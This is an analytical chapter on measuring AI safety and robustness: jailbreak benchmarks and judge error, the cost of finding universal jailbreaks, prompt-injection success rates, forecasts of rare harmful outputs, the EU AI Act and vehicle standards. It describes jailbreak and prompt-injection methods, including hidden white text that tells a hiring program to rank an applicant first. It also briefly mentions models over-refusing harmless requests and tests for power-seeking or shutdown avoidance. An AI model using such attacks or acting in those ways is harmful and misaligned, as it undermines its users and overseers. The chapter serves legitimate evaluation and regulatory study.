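For the jailbreak benchmark, Goel's group took 1,200 prompts from the public practice set and put them to each model unchanged. They then altered every prompt with each of a set of publicly known attacks and put the altered versions to the same model. The *resilience gap* is the difference between the two shares of non-violating responses:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

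For prompts about hate, the 39 text models gave acceptable responses 88.90% of the time at baseline and 63.19% under attack, a gap of 25.71 percentage points. For sexual content, the figures were 59.28% and 52.87%, a gap of 6.41 points. The models' rate fell far more on hate, but under attack it was still higher than on sexual content. A small gap can therefore mean that a model already did badly at baseline, so the gap is only useful alongside the two rates.

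Under attack, the average safety score over all twelve categories fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and none of the 39 models kept its original score. Four models kept their grade, 29 dropped by one grade, and six dropped by two. The grades are coarse, since a model could go from 24% to 46% unsafe responses and remain "Fair".

This was version 0.5, a draft that Goel and colleagues released in October 2025 to test the method. They anonymised the results and tested only open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The results therefore do not cover commercial services that add filters around a model. The 39 models came from a list of the 100 most popular, excluding any that failed to run in the test set-up. MLCommons also does not disclose the publicly known attacks it used, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

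### How much of the gap comes from the judge

Goel and colleagues replaced the safety benchmark's judge because the original was designed for mostly safe responses and could not process some of the longer prompts. They used a single new judge for both conditions. When they tested it on 921 labelled items with the attacks applied, the new judge misclassified 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe and 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe.

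A judge with these error rates would report at least 29.7% unsafe responses even for a model that never gave one. But it reported only 20.1% at baseline, so it must have raised fewer false alarms there than in the trial. A likely reason is that responses to attacks are harder to judge, in which case part of the gap comes from the judge. If the trial's error rates hold for the attacked prompts and $u$ is the true share of unsafe responses to them, then

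$$0.829\,u+0.297\,(1-u)=0.399,$$

which gives $u\approx0.19$. That is about the same as the reported baseline, which would leave almost no gap.

The trial was small and its responses may have differed from those in the benchmark, so the gap could still be real. Goel and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for grading because the reference model goes through the same process. This helps when comparing models under attack, but not when measuring the gap, because the judge seems to make different errors in the two conditions being compared.

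### Version 1.0

MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026 and published it in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts in eleven hazard categories, using a new group of judges that they calibrated against human labels. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack.

The smaller gap does not show that models have become more resistant since the draft, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed. Maple's group chose the prompts partly based on how models had responded to them. They report that the new judges also tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

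The gap varied widely between models. The three smallest, with at most 31 billion weights, had an average gap of about 21 points. The five larger ones averaged about −0.5 points, if the overall figure is a simple average of the eight models. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The models may be robust, they may fail to understand the altered prompts, or the judges may be wrong. A model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. The researchers point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

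Testers can check for unnecessary refusals by including harmless prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of about 1,000 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart. It scores harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

Both versions of the MLCommons benchmark average over attacks, but an attacker can try several and use whichever works. Suppose eleven attacks each succeed independently on 18.65% of requests. An attacker who tries them all would succeed on $1-0.8135^{11}$, or about 90%, of requests. In practice, attacks tend to fail on the same requests, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 18.65%. Adding ineffective attacks to the benchmark would also lower the average success rate without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues accept these limitations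 and do not present their grades as an assessment of risk.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

For image classifiers, researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget. For language models, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI measures the attacker's budget in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber attacks.

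FAR.AI automatically combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance on each of four commercial models.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) |
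|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

The cost for the last two models is a lower bound, because the search found no combination that worked. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. This estimate does not cover new techniques that an attacker might invent.

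FAR.AI says that its headline costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, so they are a poor guide to a skilled attacker's costs. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones, so an expert would need about a twelfth as many attempts. On Gemini, an expert would need about a twenty-sixth as many.

The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to use than a success rate, because a developer can compare it with what a likely attacker could spend. But FAR.AI's figures are for searches with its own tools, and once one attacker has paid to find a jailbreak, anyone who obtains it can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

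Testers can also measure how often attackers succeed within a set number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.16% and 17%.

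The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed rating individual jailbreaks instead of models. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft that gives each jailbreak up to three points for how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak gets no points for added capability if other tools already offer the same help. The Forum is collecting comments on the draft and advises against relying on it yet.

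### Forecasting the worst query

A model can also give a dangerous answer when nobody is trying to trick it. Language models usually choose each word or part of a word at random from probabilities the network computes, so a model can refuse a request a thousand times and then answer it. If a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will give one such answer a day on average.

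Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query $x$ produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, $p(x)$. A tester who samples one answer per query learns only whether the behaviour occurred that time. A tester who estimates $p(x)$ can see that one refused query is a thousand times more dangerous than another. If the model answers each of $n$ queries once, the chance of at least one failure is

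$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

The queries with the largest probabilities often contribute most of this risk, and a small test is likely to miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the largest values grow with the number of queries:

1. The tester estimates $p(x)$ for, say, 1,000 queries and converts each to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester notes the share of queries that score at least as high.
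3. The tester fits a straight line, $\ln(\text{share})=a\psi+b$, to these ten points.
4. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, the tester finds the score at which the line gives a share of $1/n$ and converts it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in an approximately straight line. Jones's group assume that this pattern applies to $\psi$.

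For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A line through these two points implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The highest probability among 10,000 queries should then be about $10^{-2.67}$, or one in 460, and the highest among 100,000 about $10^{-1.78}$, or one in 60. A developer who saw no probability above one in 10,000 in the test should therefore expect much higher ones when the model is in use.

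### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets up to about 1,000 times larger. They also tested for misaligned choices made without an attacker by writing 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistant, and giving the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off.

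The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of fitting a line to the ten worst.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
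| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one such answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal distribution. Underestimates matter because they make a model seem safer than it is.

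For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to compute but excludes every other wording of that answer. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were larger and so easier to estimate.

Forecasting from the line requires the test queries to come from the same source as the later ones. This condition fails when attackers adapt to the model's answers or a new group of users arrives. Jones's group compare forecasting with searching directly for the worst query, as an attacker would. A search can find failures too rare to occur in use, but it can miss others that lie outside the queries it covers. They suggest that developers use both methods.

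### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table compares a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

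| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to errors by the judge, which is again a language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo are below 63%, so the judge must have a lower error rate on their answers, but some of the failures in the table may still be false alarms.

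Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the method that made simulated driving tests faster, to reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. They shift the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more frequent, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

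Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in five. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 100 harmful answers. If each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate for the original model is $100\times0.0005/500$, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew the 500 samples from the original model instead would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

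In practice, the ratio differs for every answer, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the unsafe version produces text that the original almost never would. Angell's group therefore keeps the two versions similar, for example by using the unsafe version to generate only the beginning of an answer and the original to finish it. They choose the settings automatically using a tenth of the requests.

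The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for ordinary questions that tend to draw out flattery or invented facts, and it helped most where such answers were rare. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models. It can also underestimate the risk if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version seldom does.

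### No small distance between prompts

Text has no equivalent of the small perturbation budget that usually keeps an image's label valid. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

Angell and colleagues asked a language model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past a refusal. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

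Picking the worst of 25 wordings is a simple attack. A user who rephrases a refused request does much the same thing, perhaps without wanting to get around the rules, so the same wording could come from either an attacker or an ordinary user. The prompts in Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, had this ambiguity. Scale AI described almost all of them as clearly adversarial, but they included simple requests that a user might make while "inadvertently approaching sensitive topics".

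Safety tests sample prompts from real use, while attacks search for prompts that make the model fail, so a tester can't always tell from a prompt alone which of the two it belongs in. The MLCommons baseline does neither, because people wrote its prompts to cover hazards evenly.

A sample of real use will also contain attacks, because people copy jailbreaks that circulate on public forums, and these become part of the operational profile. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a deployed model receives, and using the fitted line to forecast how long the model can keep running at low risk. A developer could do this without separating ordinary users from attackers, although a new jailbreak could still suddenly make the forecast wrong.

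## Separate duties in the EU AI Act and in safety standards

The EU AI Act sets different duties for accidents and attacks, although a tester often can't tell from a prompt whether its author is an attacker. The Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to risk. Apart from bans, its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess credit, and to AI safety components in some regulated products.

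### Two paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under paragraph 4, they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may use redundancy for this, such as backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

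If a program that ranks job applicants reads a two-column CV straight across the page and mixes up the dates, that is an error under paragraph 4. If an applicant adds white text on a white background that tells the program to rank her first, paragraph 5 applies. The resulting rankings may be equally wrong, but the developer needs different tests for the two problems. A random sample of past CVs can be used to estimate how often the program misreads a layout, but it provides little information about the new hidden instructions that applicants will invent.

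*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 to research on non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to research on adversarial robustness. The Act calls the first "robustness" and the second "cybersecurity", while machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. High robust accuracy is therefore mainly evidence of cybersecurity in the Act's terms.

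Nolte and colleagues also note that paragraph 4 says "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 says just "resilient". Read literally, paragraph 4 is stricter, because a developer would have to keep improving the system as long as improvement is possible. But there may be no single best system. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy images and lowered it on foggy ones, so a developer has to decide which matters more. Under paragraph 5, the technical solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, so a system can presumably comply even if some attacks succeed.

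It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A customer who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is authorised to use the chatbot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts by both users and third parties to get around a system's safeguards. This interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, but paragraph 5 does not mention users.

Article 15 applies to systems, while most of the research that Nolte and colleagues compare it with concerns models. The program that ranks applicants may combine a text extractor, a language model and a filter for suspicious instructions. The language model's robust accuracy alone does not show whether the whole program meets either paragraph.

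Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, so buyers should at least learn what the developer measured. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), an overview of duties under the Act, Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover robustness and cybersecurity, including their limitations.

### Attacks as a test in Article 55

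Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Providers must carry out adversarial testing, which involves attacking their own models, to identify and reduce such risks, whereas Article 15 requires developers to guard against attacks.

A provider testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer. A jailbreak can get an answer for experts to assess. If the answer is useless, the jailbreak poses little danger in this field, even if it works every time. A useful answer means the provider has found a serious risk, even if nobody outside the company knows the jailbreak yet.

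Nolte and colleagues observe that Article 55 does not require providers to make their models robust. It does require cybersecurity, but *Regulating AI Agents* distinguishes protecting a model against theft or copying from making a deployed system resist manipulation, which Article 15 covers. A provider therefore doesn't breach Article 55 just because its model is often jailbroken. It must still reduce any resulting systemic risk, which it could do with filters or by removing dangerous material from the training data.

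This can leave a gap for companies that build on someone else's model. The developer of the program that ranks applicants has to meet Article 15 but usually can't retrain the language model inside it. The model's provider can retrain it, but Article 55 doesn't require a repair unless the weakness contributes to a systemic risk, and a manipulated shortlist for one job is very unlikely to do that.

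### New dates and late standards

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk systems. The table combines the regulation's dates with those for general-purpose models from *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
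|---|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; enforcement by the EU's AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to test them with adversarial attacks, but it doesn't yet require developers of high-risk systems to make those systems withstand such attacks.

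High-risk systems that are on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that started selling a hiring program to private employers in 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged after researchers publish a new attack on it in 2029. If retraining the program against that attack counted as a significant change, the company would have a reason not to retrain it.

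The main reason for the delay was that *harmonised standards* were late. These technical documents turn a legal requirement into something a developer can check, and a developer who follows one can presume that the product meets the requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have divided the subject as Article 15 does, with one draft on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity. In November 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) still found that robustness was not defined precisely enough and that the standards' level of detail was uncertain. In October 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) stated that Article 15 sets expectations but gives auditors no operational specification. If hidden instructions fool the hiring program in 5% of attempts, its developer can't tell from the law whether that is an appropriate level of robustness.

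Developers have a second way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that a high-risk system counts as meeting that part if it meets the essential requirements of a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. This rule does not apply to robustness.

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". This covers both accidents and attacks, and no network could satisfy it literally. The second part of the series, on formal methods, makes the definition practical by having the engineer first specify a set of inputs. The engineer can then check whether the network's answer stays stable throughout the set, or whether the network can reach a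 forbidden output. The proofs for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks included both kinds of check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* likewise defines robustness testing in terms of acceptable behaviour under defined changes. Whoever writes the specification chooses those changes, which is the most important decision.

### Three standards for road vehicles

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. They belong to a group of products with their own safety laws, as do aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The European Union plans to add corresponding AI requirements to those laws. In the meantime, car makers can use international standards that separate accidents from attacks even more strictly.

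An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise although every part works as designed. A network that overlooks a white trailer against a bright sky may have no fault in this sense, because it was simply not good enough for the scene. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. These belong to ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a faster and less settled kind of document than a full standard.)

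| Standard | Source of danger | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but not well enough | Tests of known dangerous scenarios, and enough further testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptable |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attacker | An analysis of each threat's possible harm and feasibility, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in an AI component, including outputs that are not good enough | A safety argument based on the requirements, training data, tests and monitoring in use |

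Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. They try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. An attacker's methods can help them do the latter. For example, a gradient search like DeepXplore's might find a realistic road scene that makes a car steer wrongly and that could occur without an attacker. Used this way, the search has the same purpose as the adversarial testing in Article 55.

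Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers can rate an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the vehicle it would need. Robust accuracy is of limited use here, because it usually assumes an attacker with full access to the network. Stickers on road signs are a more relevant threat, and their rare success against the four commercial cars suggests a low rating. The rating would have to rise if someone published a pattern that worked reliably, because other attackers could then print it.

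The same image can fall under either standard, depending on intent. If ordinary graffiti makes a network misread a stop sign, safety engineers have to deal with it under ISO 21448, but security engineers are responsible if somebody painted the same patches to fool cars. A weakness can go unaddressed when the safety engineers dismiss it as an attack and the security engineers accept the risk because the attack is difficult. Neither group would then check whether dirt or shadows could have the same effect. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers can avoid this by treating the network's sensitivity as a shortcoming of the AI component and investigating all its possible causes.

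Successful attacks can reveal such shortcomings, but unsuccessful ones are harder to use in a safety argument. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the lack of clear assurance evidence from attack and defence techniques, which means nobody can use them directly to certify a network. The survey looks to verification and testing instead, including coverage-guided tests, though later work on neuron coverage gives little support to using coverage this way. A certification authority could still give some weight to a failed attack if independent specialists had designed it for the particular network, since the history of broken defences shows how much the choice of attacker matters.

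### Safety as a property of the whole system

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples* that safety is a property of a whole system, not of an algorithm alone, because it depends on whether the system stops errors before they do harm. Even a perfect measurement of a network's robustness would therefore not show whether a car or a bank's lending process is safe. In their example, a bank's algorithm decides who receives credit, and an employee checks every decision. The algorithm can then be safe to operate even if it is sensitive to adversarial examples. This assumes that the employee notices the errors, which someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day without reading them would not do.

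Serban and colleagues compare robustness with an engineer's *safety factor*, which measures how far a structure's strength exceeds the greatest load it should ever carry. A bridge built for 20 tonnes that should never carry more than 10 has a safety factor of 2. Similarly, they want a vehicle designed for temperatures up to 40 degrees to keep working reasonably well at 41. They add that a safety factor only makes sense if engineers know the expected limits and have shown that the system is safe within them.

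Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. ReluVal proved 721 of 1,000 images of handwritten digits safe when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 levels. If the greatest disturbance expected in use were 1 level per pixel, its proofs would establish a safety factor of 2 for only those 721 images. The other 279 might or might not be safe at 2 levels. A bridge's load is also a single quantity, so a bridge that holds 20 tonnes will normally hold 15. But images can change in many ways, and a proof about small brightness changes doesn't cover an image shifted sideways by one pixel.

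A car with two sensors illustrates the argument about systems. Suppose its camera and radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, the car overlooks one obstacle in a million. If the camera's network has a robust accuracy of only 10%, an attacker who can alter the camera's picture hides 90% of obstacles from it. The radar still detects 999 in 1,000, so the car overlooks only 0.09% of the attacked obstacles, slightly fewer than a car with one sensor and no attacker. Judging the car by the network's robust accuracy would therefore greatly overstate the danger.

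The result depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 5% of them, and that each misses 0.05% in other weather. Each sensor still misses about one obstacle in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle about once in 40,000, 25 times as often as before. Safety engineers can discover this dependence by testing both sensors in the same rain, but an attacker can create dependence deliberately. If a second attack hides an obstacle from the radar half the time, the two attacks together work in 45% of attempts.

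Redundancy also has a drawback, because the attacker can try to make the camera report an obstacle that isn't there. The table shows how often each attack succeeds, assuming that the attacker targets only the camera, that a false obstacle also fools the camera 90% of the time, and that the radar reports a false obstacle one time in 1,000.

| The car brakes if | Attacker hides a real obstacle | Attacker creates a false obstacle |
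|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.09% | 90% |
| both sensors report an obstacle | 90% | 0.09% |

The first rule protects the car against hidden obstacles but lets an attacker make it brake suddenly on a motorway. The second prevents this sudden braking but lets an attacker hide an obstacle. The network's low robust accuracy therefore still matters wherever the camera alone can determine what the car does. Engineers could reduce the problem with a third sensor and a majority vote, as long as the attacker can't fool two of the three.

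These figures support Serban and colleagues on the main point, since the same network can be part of a safe car or a dangerous one. They also suggest why Article 15 mentions redundancy under errors and faults rather than under attacks, as backups work best when no attacker is trying to make them fail together. For some tasks, the second sensor offers no backup. Radar can detect a stop sign as an object but can't read it, so unless the car has a map showing where to stop, its safety at the junction depends on the camera.
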